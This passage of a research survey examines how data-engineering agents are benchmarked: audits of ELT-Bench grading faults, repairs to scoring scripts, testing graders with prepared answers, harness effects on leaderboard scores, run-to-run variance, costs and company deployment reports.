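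| Harness | Model | Test | Pipelines loaded | Data models correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 37% | 1% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 73% | 11.3% |
| SWE-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 96% | 22.7% |
| ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 98% | 20.2% |
| SWE-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Repaired | 96% | 32.5% |
| ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Repaired | 98% | 32.5% |

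With SWE-Agent, switching to the newer model raised the share of correct data models by about 22 points, and the repairs raised it by another 10. Loading is now close to solved, and the repairs didn't affect it.

The 1% in the first row is very low, even for the older model. Jin and colleagues, the source of the first two rows, ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in several harnesses and got 11.3% with OpenHands, a platform for software development agents. SWE-Agent seems to have held the older model back. Among the pipelines it had loaded, 17.5% of the data models failed because a mistaken call to Airbyte returned so much text that the conversation no longer fitted in the model's prompt. So the jump from 1% to 22.7% fairly measures how much the new model improved SWE-Agent's results, but it exaggerates how much agents in general had improved.

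### Tracing each mismatch to its cause

With the newer model, SWE-Agent failed the transformation stage on 81 of the 100 pipelines. The tables it built there had 660 columns that didn't match the gold tables. A data model has on average about 12 columns and passes only if all of them match, so one faulty column in the test is enough to fail a correct table.

For each mismatched column, a language-model agent looked for a SQL query that would reproduce the gold values from the source data. Comparing that query with the one the tested agent had written shows where the two part ways, for example at a join or a unit of measurement. A data engineer then decided whether the agent or the test was at fault and assigned a cause:

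| At fault | Cause | Columns | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Wrong logic in the SQL | 221 | 33.5% |
| Agent | Wrong type of join | 157 | 23.8% |
| Agent | Other mistakes | 64 | 9.7% |
| Test | The script rejects a correct output | 156 | 23.6% |
| Test | The column's description is ambiguous | 32 | 4.8% |
| Test | No reasonable query yields the gold values | 30 | 4.5% |

The agent was therefore responsible for 67.0% of the mismatches. In most of these cases, the agent understood the calculation but carried it out incorrectly. One frequent mistake was to drop rows by using an inner join, which keeps only rows that have a match in the other table. A table of customers built this way leaves out everyone who has never placed an order. Another was to use `LIMIT 1` to find a maximum when several rows were tied. Agents also made wrong assumptions that a quick look at the data would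 have corrected. For example, they filtered for "USA" in a column that contains "United States".

The largest group of faults in the test is false negatives. One column is described as "The GNP growth rate of the country", where GNP is gross national product. The agent divided the change in GNP by the old GNP and got 0.0441 for Aruba, but the gold table has 4.41. For all 178 countries with a value, the gold figure is exactly 100 times the agent's. The agent's formula was right and the description didn't ask for percentages, but the script compared the values as text and found no match in the column.

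Wrong gold values are rarer but harder to explain. In a database from a question-and-answer site, a column should be 1 if "the most influential user" wrote the post and 0 otherwise. The gold column has a 1 for 56 posts by two users who each have a reputation score of 995, ranking about 306th. Posts by the user with the highest reputation score, 87,393, have a 0. The auditors tried five definitions of influence, including most posts and most upvotes, and none reproduced the gold column.

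This case also shows why a high match rate can be misleading. No post is 1 under both definitions, yet choosing the user with the highest reputation matches the gold column on 98.63% of the 91,966 posts, only because nearly every post is 0 under both.

An ambiguous description is a different kind of fault because the gold values fit one sensible reading of it. For example, one column is for the number of matches a football team won "in the 2010 season". The agent counted wins in the 2009/2010 season, and its counts agreed with the gold values for only about 40% of teams. Counts for the 2010/2011 season agree for every team.

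Assigning these categories takes some judgement. The growth rate could also count as an ambiguous description, since many people would expect a percentage. One engineer classified all 660 columns, and the auditors then measured agreement between annotators on 50 of them. Kappa was 0.85 on whether the agent or the test was at fault and 0.76 on the exact cause.

Of the 81 failed pipelines, only 12 failed solely because of the test. The auditors emphasise the 67 (82.7%) that contain at least one fault in the test, but 55 of those also contain a mistake by the agent and would have failed anyway.

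### Repairing the script and deleting columns

Most of the repairs were to the comparison script. The new version:

- treats "true" and 1 as the same value, and "false" and 0
- allows small differences between decimal numbers
- recognises a percentage and the equivalent fraction as equal
- accepts different ways of representing a missing value
- ignores the order of rows when the task doesn't specify one

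These changes alone raised SWE-Agent's score from 46 data models to 61.

The 30 columns with wrong gold values were harder to repair. The audit agent had proposed a corrected query for each. To test these proposals, three data engineers independently wrote their own queries without seeing the gold values or the agent's proposals. On average, two engineers agreed on 57.8% of the columns. On six columns, all three got different results. At least two engineers agreed on each of the other 24, but their result matched the agent's proposal on only 10.

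The auditors therefore deleted the 30 columns rather than replace their gold values, which would have swapped one unreliable answer for another. The deletion removed 1.2% of the benchmark's columns and no complete data models, and it alone raised the score from 46 to 50.

The two repairs together gave 66, one more than the total expected from their separate gains of 15 and 4. At least one data model had both kinds of fault and so needed both repairs.

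The auditors left the 32 ambiguous columns as they were. They argue that dealing with unclear requirements is part of the job and that a benchmark should test it. A good engineer would ask which season the customer meant by "the 2010 season", but ELT-Bench has nobody to ask. The agent has to guess, and a wrong guess fails the whole data model. A simulated user like the one in BIRD-INTERACT would be a better test of how agents handle ambiguity. If the aim is to test the SQL instead, the script could accept either season, as Spider 2.0's scripts do when annotators supply several gold tables. The effect on the score is limited, since 32 columns can account for at most 32 of the 137 data models that still fail.

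ELT-Bench has kept changing. By August 2026 its data page, *ELT-Bench Inputs*, listed a fifth version of the gold tables, with separate sets for Snowflake, Databricks and Redshift. Each set has 202 tables, one fewer than the original 203 data models. An ELT-Bench score therefore needs a version number to be meaningful.

### What an audit of failures can miss

Because the auditors looked for faults only in columns that had failed, their repairs could only raise the score. If the agent's output and the gold table contain the same mistake, the column passes and nobody examines it.

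Wrong answers were often marked right on BIRD, where reviewers corrected questions whether or not agents had passed them. Jin and Zhu report that, out of 100 answers per agent, the corrections changed an average of 16.4 from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. ELT-Bench may well have the same problem, since 123 of its 203 data models come from BIRD's databases and questions. If so, the 32.5% figure is too high.

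The auditors did check their new script against human judgement. Three engineers looked at 50 columns and decided whether the agent's values were equivalent to the gold values:

- On 20 columns that only the new script accepts, the engineers sided with the new script every time.
- On 15 columns that both scripts accept, the engineers also agreed every time.
- On 15 columns that both scripts reject, the published results contradict each other, so they can't show how many correct outputs the new script still rejects.

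The first result is good evidence that the new script isn't far too lenient. It doesn't rule out a moderate error rate, because if one in ten of the newly accepted columns were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no wrong columns 12% of the time.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the engineers were judging whether two sets of values were equivalent, and two columns with the same mistake are equivalent. To find shared mistakes, the engineers would have to write queries from scratch for a random sample of the columns that passed, as they did for the 30 disputed ones.

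The ReAct agent provides another check on the repairs, because the auditors hadn't examined its failures. Its score rose from 41 data models to 66, a larger gain than SWE-Agent's, so the repairs don't merely fit the outputs of one harness. The two agents tied at 66 but passed different sets of data models. However, both ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and probably share its tendencies, such as writing rates as fractions. A model that usually writes percentages might gain less.

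### Testing a grader with prepared answers

An audit like this can start only after a full run of ELT-Bench has finished, which takes several days and costs hundreds of dollars in model fees. Finding the faults before releasing the test would be cheaper.

Jin and colleagues knew that BIRD had many errors, so they reviewed the BIRD queries they reused and corrected the faults they found. They also ran about ten test queries on each finished data model. But these checks targeted the gold tables, while 156 of the 218 mismatches that the auditors blamed on the test came from how the script compared values.

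A grading script is a program, so developers can test it by giving it submissions whose correct grade they already know:

| Prepared submission | Correct grade | Fault it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reference solution | Full marks | A script that doesn't work at all |
| A correct result in another format | Full marks | False negatives, as with the growth rate |
| The reference solution with a mistake added | Less than full marks | Test data or rules that let wrong work pass |
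| No work at all | Fail | Points for an idle agent |
| A finished run, graded twice | The same grade both times | A grader that alters what it grades |

DataClawEval's developers used the third kind of submission to test both the data and the script. For each task, Meng and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Experts put a deliberate mistake into the reference program, while making sure that it still ran.
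2. They ran the correct and the altered program on the task's input data. If both gave the same output, the data couldn't expose the mistake. A language model then revised the request, the table structure or the rows until the outputs differed.
3. They ran the grading script on both. The correct program had to get full marks and the altered one had to get less.

The earlier question about returned orders at Norwegian shops shows why both checks matter. If the altered query omits the country condition, it still returns the same two shops, so step 2 fails. Adding a Swedish shop with 31 orders fixes the data, because the altered query then returns three shops. But a script that checks only whether Bergen and Oslo appear in the answer would still give the longer list full marks, and step 3 would reveal that.

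The procedure covers only the mistakes that the experts thought of. Also, because DataClawEval gives partial credit, an altered program passes step 3 if it loses even a single point. A stricter rule would set a maximum score for each altered program, based on how serious the mistake is.

*GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of agents that write code for games, gives an idea of how much such checks matter. Its developers altered solutions to 36 tasks to make 666 faulty versions, each breaking one requirement. They then weakened their grader in two ways and counted how many faulty versions passed. They also regraded the 720 solutions that agents had submitted, 488 of which had failed under the full grader.

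| Weakened grader | Altered solutions that passed | Failed submissions that now passed | Change in the average solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks only the final state | 236 of 666 (35%) | 64 of 488 (13%) | +8.9 points |
| Runs only one visible scenario | 508 of 666 (76%) | 418 of 488 (86%) | +58.1 points |

The reference solutions still passed, so a developer who tested the grader only on correct work would not have noticed the problem. Running game code in one scenario is much like running a query on one test database, and both tests have the same weakness.

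When Lei and colleagues tested Spider 2.0's scripts, they included correct results in various formats. A test like that could have caught the growth-rate problem in ELT-Bench. DataClawEval's altered programs could not have caught it, because the reference program always produces its own format. Meng and colleagues rely on a final expert review to make sure other correct solutions get full marks.

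Grading a run twice detects an easily overlooked fault, in which the grader changes the environment it is grading. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grading function that did this and didn't restore the environment, so later code saw a different state from the one the agent had left. The same could happen on a database task if a script tests an agent's function by calling it and the function inserts a row. A second grading would then find an extra row. The paper recommends two automatic checks for any agent test. The first grades the same finished run twice and requires the same verdict. The second confirms that the environment still holds the agent's final state after the session ends. Neither check needs a reference solution, a language model or a person.

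None of these methods is good at finding a wrong gold value. The column on the most influential user could pass every row of the table with a wrong gold value, because the reference solution that produced the value always matches it. Spider 2.0's scripts went through this kind of testing, and many of its gold queries were still wrong.

### Agents as reviewers

To find wrong gold values, someone has to solve or check each item independently, and language-model agents can do part of this while people are still writing the test. Jin and Zhu propose a procedure that uses SAR-Agent, the agent they used to audit BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. An annotator writes a question and its gold query, and the agent returns a report on them within minutes. If the agent finds no fault, the item is finished. If it reports one, the annotator either revises the item or asks an expert to decide, and the agent checks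 every revised item again.

Quick feedback helps, because an annotator who learns about a missing `DISTINCT` on the first day can avoid repeating the mistake in the next hundred queries. Accepting items without human review is risky, though. SAR-Agent missed about three-quarters of the faults that Zhu and colleagues' experts found in BIRD's training items, and their figures imply that more than half of the items it passed were faulty. A newer model than o3 would probably find more faults, but a developer should still have people check a random sample of the items that the agent accepts.

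Other groups run audit agents on finished benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses language models to cross-check the parts of a benchmark against each other. In ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, it found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Auditing 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15.

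The largest audit of this kind, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in the instructions, environment and grading of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them.

This figure is probably somewhat too high. When people reviewed 56 of the reported major faults, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The agent also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed repairs for 21 faults, and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. That model could read records of agents' runs as well as the instructions and the grading code. Across eight benchmarks, access to such records increased the number of tasks with a reported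 major fault.

In DABstep, an audited benchmark of multi-step questions about financial records, leaving out every task with a reported fault, major or minor, raised the average score by about 12.8 points. Some of that rise could be an artefact. An auditor that reads failed runs may be more inclined to find fault with tasks that agents fail, and dropping those tasks raises the average even if nothing is wrong with them. Wang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that agents' failures did not explain the additional faults. But a task can be both faulty and hard, and an agent that fails it might still fail after a repair. ELT-Bench-Verified gives firmer evidence because it kept all 203 data models and repaired the grading, so its 10-point gain doesn't come from leaving out the hardest ones.

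## How well do agents do now, and which scores can be compared?

Leading systems score above 90% on two public tests, while the best results on the other main tests range from 17% to 82%. Few of these scores are comparable, because the tests differ in their questions, harnesses and grading. These are the latest published standings on the main ones:

| Test | Best score | System | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
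| DAB, older version (54 questions) | 94.67% | Permute's system with Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow (547) | 90.31% | Native mini | May 2026 |
| BIRD leaderboard | 82% | Highest entry | August 2026 |
| DataClawEval (100) | 74.9 out of 100 | GPT-5.5 in CodeBuddy | July 2026 |
| DAB, current version (104) | 57% | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 2026 |
| DAComp, changes to a repository (50) | 20% | GPT-5 in DE-Agent | March 2026 |
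| DSABench (815) | 16.99% | Best configuration tested | 2026 |

The BIRD figure comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*. They also report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra score in the mid-80s, and that their own fine-tuned model, ReViSQL-K2.6, beats the human score of 92.96% when it takes a majority vote over 16 samples. However, the model scores are not directly comparable with the human score, because the models were tested on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, a corrected selection of 498 BIRD questions, while the human score comes from the original BIRD, which has more errors.

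None of the scores in the table comes from the GPT-6 series, but *Era by Eon* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in its test of enterprise questions that depend on hidden knowledge. Each agent attempted eight questions three times. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in 18 of 24 runs in one harness and 15 in another, and GPT-6 Astra in 13 and 12. Eight questions are too few to establish which model is better at data work in general.

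Some easier tests no longer separate the best models. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* reports that no model earned an A on the company's 43-item exam until July 2026, and by November four models passed every item. In *DSAgentBench*, the best of 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.70% of 275 data-science tasks, and every open-source model completed less than 1%. The benchmark's agents have to operate a real computer environment, and many failed at that rather than at the analysis.

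### The same model in different harnesses

On the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard, changing the harness can matter more than changing the model. Lei and colleagues list several models both in their own Spider-Agent and in harnesses that other teams built for this kind of question:

| Model | In Spider-Agent | In a specialised harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 23.58% | 31.26% (ReFoRCE) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.78% | 38.03% (ReFoRCE) |
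| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.78% | 61.43% (WindAgent) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55% | 63.80% (DSR-SQL) |

Claude Sonnet 4 scores more than twice as high as DeepSeek-R1 when both run in Spider-Agent, but DeepSeek-R1 has the highest score in the table when it runs in a different agent. The teams submitted these entries at different times, and both the questions and the scoring changed during 2025, so some of the differences may come from those changes rather than from the models or agents.

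A more controlled comparison comes from Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sirius Deliver*. They built an agent for Tencent that turns a business request into a scheduled job in a data warehouse, and tested it on 200 past requests. In one experiment they kept the CodeBuddy harness, the tools and the model fixed. They then added their own components, which choose the next step, check the job before submission and diagnose it after a failure:

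| Model | Without the components | With the components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.0% | 74.0% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash with the components scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 without them. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points, so that difference could be due to chance. Every model scored 12 to 16 points higher with the components than without them, and chance is unlikely to explain that gain.

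Switching between general-purpose harnesses has a smaller effect. In the same study, GPT-5.5 scored 64.5% in Codex and 68.0% in CodeBuddy with the same basic tools, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.5% in Claude Code and 70.0% in CodeBuddy. DAComp reports business-report scores for six models in both its own harness and OpenHands, and the scores differ by 0.5 to 3.9 points. So the large gains seem to come from building knowledge of the task into the harness.

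The best harness can also depend on the question. *Era by Eon* has a second set of questions, whose answers the agent can compute from the data. On these, GPT-6 Astra got 24 runs right in a harness that lets it write code and 8 in one that doesn't. Writing code gave it no advantage on the hidden-knowledge questions.

DataClawEval ran all 16 models in CodeBuddy, so its ranking mostly compares models. The current DAB ranking compares combinations of model and agent setup, because GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple ReAct loop. Ma and colleagues also ran three models in the same ReAct loop on 54 questions. On an average attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60%, Claude Opus 4.6 55% and GPT-5.2 29%.

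### Two versions of DAB

The standings list DAB scores of both 94.67% and 57%, and part of this gap comes from differences in the questions. Judging by the number of questions in each dataset, the current version adds five datasets of ten questions each to the 12 datasets in the older version. GPT-5.5 averages 63% on the original 12 and 45% on the five new ones, so a team that reports only on the older version is using an easier test.

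The rest of the gap comes from the system. According to *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.51% on the 54 questions in the benchmark's own harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.13% in Permute's harness, and adding a component trained to recognise the same kind of data under different names raised this to 94.67%. The first improvement came from changing both the model and the harness, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Adding the component produced 22 more correct answers in 270 attempts.

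Permute's system also prepares a map of each dataset before it receives any questions, while an ordinary agent starts each question without one. This preparation is reasonable for a company that will query the same data for years, but it means the two scores measure different things.

Permute's average of 94.67% over 12 datasets is surprising because no agent in the experiments by Ma and colleagues solved any of the three questions about patents. Even with perfect scores on the other 11 datasets, Permute's system must have succeeded in at least 6 of its 15 attempts at those questions to reach that average. Permute reports that outsiders validated the results, but it has not released the code, so other researchers can't find out how the system solved them.

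### Other settings that break a comparison

Some teams score agents on only part of a test. *HybridResearcher* (2026) uses the 135 SQLite questions of the 547 in Spider 2.0-Lite, because the other 412 need access to BigQuery or Snowflake. This choice doesn't depend on the results, so it isn't cherry-picking. But the subset has one SQL dialect instead of three, and the agent receives the database schema in its prompt, so its score shouldn't be compared with scores on the full Spider 2.0-Lite.

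Even the full Lite and Snow versions give very different results. AutoLink with DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.92% on Lite in its own paper and 54.84% on the Snow leaderboard.

Since April 2025, teams have also been able to download a list of the tables that each Spider 2.0 question needs. An agent that uses the list doesn't have to search for the right tables. Lei and colleagues require teams to disclose that they used it, and they mark those entries and leave them out of the ranking. A company that quotes its score on its own website doesn't have to disclose this.

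The test itself has also changed. According to the project's README, Lei and colleagues changed the Snow questions in July 2025 and the scoring scripts that October. They then updated the affected leaderboard entries, but scores in older papers remain as published. The leaderboard page, however, states that the questions "remain fixed" while the maintainers check the scoring.

Many leading systems are company products with few public details, so they are hard for researchers to build on. The top four entries on Spider 2.0-Snow don't name the language model they use. The highest entry with a paper cited on the leaderboard is DSR-SQL, in 13th place with 63.80%, about 27 points below the top entry.

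Outside checks can help, but they take effort. Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard* ranks validated and unvalidated results separately, and the maintainers used to try to validate any entry that reached the top ten. They have stopped accepting validation requests while they prepare a second version, so new scores appear only in the unvalidated ranking.

Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* is a weak source. It reports a score of 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52.9% for Interfaze's own product. The table doesn't specify the harness, and Interfaze benefits from its product scoring higher.

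### How can a system score 90% on a test with so many faults?

The audit of Spider 2.0-Snow found faults in 76 of 121 questions, or 62.8%. If that rate held for all 547 questions, about 344 would be faulty and 203 sound. A score of 90.31% means 494 correct answers. Even if the system got every sound question right, it would also need:

`494 − 203 = 291`

That is 85% of the faulty questions, an estimate that assumes the 121 audited questions are typical. Even without that assumption, the system passed at least 23 of the 76 questions that the auditors had faulted, because it failed only 53 questions in total.

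One explanation is that the maintainers have repaired the gold queries. The audit covered the August 2025 versions, before the October repair, so the current error rate could be well below 62.8%.

Some faults also leave the graded result unchanged. A gold query that lacks a `DISTINCT` still returns the right rows if the data has no repeats. A system still passes on an ambiguous question if it happens to choose the annotator's reading. Spider 2.0's scripts check only certain columns, so an error in another column does not affect the score.

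A third possibility is that developers have fitted their systems to the references. On 24 December 2024, Lei and colleagues announced that they were releasing a small share of the gold queries and all the gold answers, so that teams could score themselves. However, according to another passage in the README, only some of the answers are public. Lei and colleagues advise against training on the gold queries.

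A developer can fit a system to a benchmark without cheating. Suppose a developer compares a system's failures with the gold answers and notices that seven differ only in quotation marks, which the gold queries remove even though the questions don't call for it. With a rule that strips quotation marks from every result, the system would get seven more questions right, a gain of 1.3 points. It would be no better at analysis, and it might do worse for a customer who wants the marks. A developer who tries 20 versions and submits the best one also gains a little from luck.

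The three explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results on tests that somebody could run:

| Test | If the references are now right | If the faults are harmless | If the system is fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit the current references again | Few faults | Many faults | Many faults |
| Run the system's query and the gold query on altered data | They agree | They often disagree | They often agree, mistakes included |
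| Ask new, private questions about the same databases | A score near 90% | A score near 90% | A much lower score |

ParSEval, a tool by Chen and colleagues, could run the second test. It generates databases with repeated rows, empty values and other features that expose differences between queries. But it needs the system's SQL, and the maintainers ask agents for result tables instead.

An easier check would be to look at the questions whose gold answers the audit found to be wrong. In one, the gold query swaps latitude and longitude and returns the weather in Ukraine instead of the Persian Gulf. If the reference hasn't been corrected, a system that uses the function correctly should fail this question. A system that returns the Ukrainian weather has either made the same mistake or learned the expected answer, and many such matches would be hard to explain by chance.

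Nobody has published results from these tests for the leading systems, so a score of 90.31% is good evidence that a system can reproduce Spider 2.0-Snow's reference answers but much weaker evidence that it answers 90% of such questions correctly.

### Answers that an agent can look up or remember

When a task's answers are public, an agent with internet access can look them up during the test, and a model may have seen them in training.

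Ma and colleagues addressed the first problem in their DAB experiments by turning off network access. Four of DAB's datasets come from existing benchmarks. One of these contains news articles whose category labels are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, so an agent with network access could have downloaded the labels instead of classifying the articles. The restriction also removes documentation that an analyst would normally consult, but that seems a minor loss.

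It doesn't prevent a model from answering from memorized data. DAB's changes to the data help somewhat, because an agent still has to match altered identifiers. But the reference answers come from the original public data, so a model that has memorized a book's publisher doesn't need to extract it from the text. DAB's questions and grading scripts are now public too, so later models may have been trained on them.

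Public answers let anyone verify a score, but they also make it easier to get a high one without solving the problem. A private test avoids this, but outsiders can't check it. Xie and colleagues can't release their 200 cases because the cases contain confidential schemas, and they point readers to DataClawEval as a public companion.

### What one run leaves out

The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. As a result, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, can be much higher than pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

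Suppose an agent succeeds in two of five runs. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and only one of them contains all three failures:

`pass@3 = 1 − C(3, 3) / C(5, 3) = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9`

`pass^3 = C(2, 3) / C(5, 3) = 0/10 = 0`

With only two successes, no group of three runs can consist entirely of successes, so the score is zero. The agent could still succeed three times in a row in other runs. If its true success rate were 40%, it would do so 6.4% of the time.

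An average over tasks hides this difference. One agent might always solve the same 40% of tasks, while another solves every task 40% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 40%. The first also has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 40%, while the second has a pass@3 of 78% and a pass^3 of 6%. A company could assign the first agent to the tasks it solves and trust the results, but it would have to check every result from the second.

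Meng and colleagues ran each of four models three times on DataClawEval. Hy3 solved 75.51% of the tasks in at least one run but only 48.98% in all three, a gap of 26.53 percentage points. The gap was 8.16 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.35 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 19.39 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The percentages fit a set of 98 tasks, of which Hy3 solved 74 at least once and 48 every time, so its results varied between runs on 26 tasks.

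The main DataClawEval ranking uses a single run per task. The top six models are within two points, from 74.9 for GPT-5.5 to 73.0 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Judging by the variation on single tasks, an overall score could easily move by one to three points on another run, so GPT-5.5's lead of 0.6 points over Claude Opus 4.8 means very little. The best model also depends on the engine. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored highest on FlinkSQL (85.0) and Claude Opus 4.8 on PySpark (83.8), so a company that uses one engine should look at that engine's scores first.

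The rules on *Data Agent Benchmark*, EPIC Data Lab's website for DAB, require at least five runs per question. Every dataset counts equally, so a question counts for much more in a dataset with few questions. In the 54-question version, each question is worth 4.2 points in a dataset with two questions and 0.6 points in a dataset with 13.

Repeating questions doesn't make up for having few of them. In one harness in *Era by Eon*, Claude Fable 5.1 made 24 runs on eight questions, failing every run on two of them and passing every run on the other six. The paper gives a 95% interval of 55% to 88% for the success rate, which fits a calculation that treats the 24 runs as independent. But the repeats added almost no information about how the model would do on other questions. If each question is counted once, the same formula gives 41% to 93%.

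### Cost

Ma and colleagues ran three agents on 104 DAB questions, five times at each of three levels of help. The 4,680 attempts cost $4,346, or about 93 cents each. The team points out that this total is a barrier for university groups. The cost also explains why many papers report only one run.

In the main experiment, the most expensive agent was the least accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $705 and solved 48% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 cost $484 and solved 57%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $294 and solved 52%. GPT-5.5 usually wrote one large Python program that inspected the schemas, queried the databases and combined the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands and made about twice as many model calls.

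Failed attempts can be expensive. On the security vulnerabilities dataset, 50 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $269 and 8% succeeded, so each correct answer cost about $67. On the books dataset, each correct answer cost about 21 cents.

DataClawEval shows a similarly weak link between tokens used and score. Across its 16 models, the correlation is about 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Gemini 3.5 Flash used 974,000 tokens per task and scored 73.3, while GPT-5.5 used 300,000 and scored 74.9. GPT-5.3 Codex used the fewest, 271,000, and scored 66.4. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show that any one model would score as well with a smaller token budget. Token counts also don't measure cost, because prices per token differ between models.

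Spending more to take several samples and vote can also improve accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that ReViSQL-K2.6 costs 56 cents per question with 16 samples, or 12–15% of the cost of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. That implies roughly $4 per question for the larger models, which is a lot for a company that asks thousands of questions a day.

### What companies report from deployment

Tencent has published the most detailed account, using its own figures. Xie and colleagues report that their agent handled 18,240 sessions in two months, for about 3,600 users a month. It completed 87.2% of them successfully, and in 73.5% nobody had to edit the code or settings before submission.

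They also ran a one-month randomised trial with 70 experienced engineers, half of whom used the agent. The median time to deliver a job fell from 228 minutes to 23, and the engineer's own work from 95 minutes to 11. The share of jobs that eventually succeeded was almost the same, at 97.6% with the agent and 98.1% without it. Both rates include repairs by people, so 97.6% is the success rate for engineers working with the agent, not for the agent alone.

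The trial is good evidence that the agent saved time, at least for Tencent's platform and engineers. It is weaker evidence that the tables were correct, because a job can run successfully and still contain an error that goes unnoticed. In a separate test, the agent's check before submission caught 75.9% of real problems.

*OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026) reports that OpenAI began selling a data agent in September 2026 without publishing any accuracy figure. Arpan Shah, a manager at OpenAI, told Kerner that everyone at the company can now answer their own data questions. Shah also described an internal benchmark that compares the product with OpenAI's own data tools, but he gave no results.

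InfoQ's *从AI取数到智能分析* (2026), an engineer's account of an earlier project, describes a team that relied on a leaderboard and then got much lower scores on its own test. The team began in 2024, when the best systems scored 85% to 91% on Spider. Its first version, built in less than a week, searched an index of about a million tables and wrote the SQL in one step. On the team's simplified test of about 50 questions, 50% to 60% of the queries were valid SQL, and fewer than 40% returned the right result.
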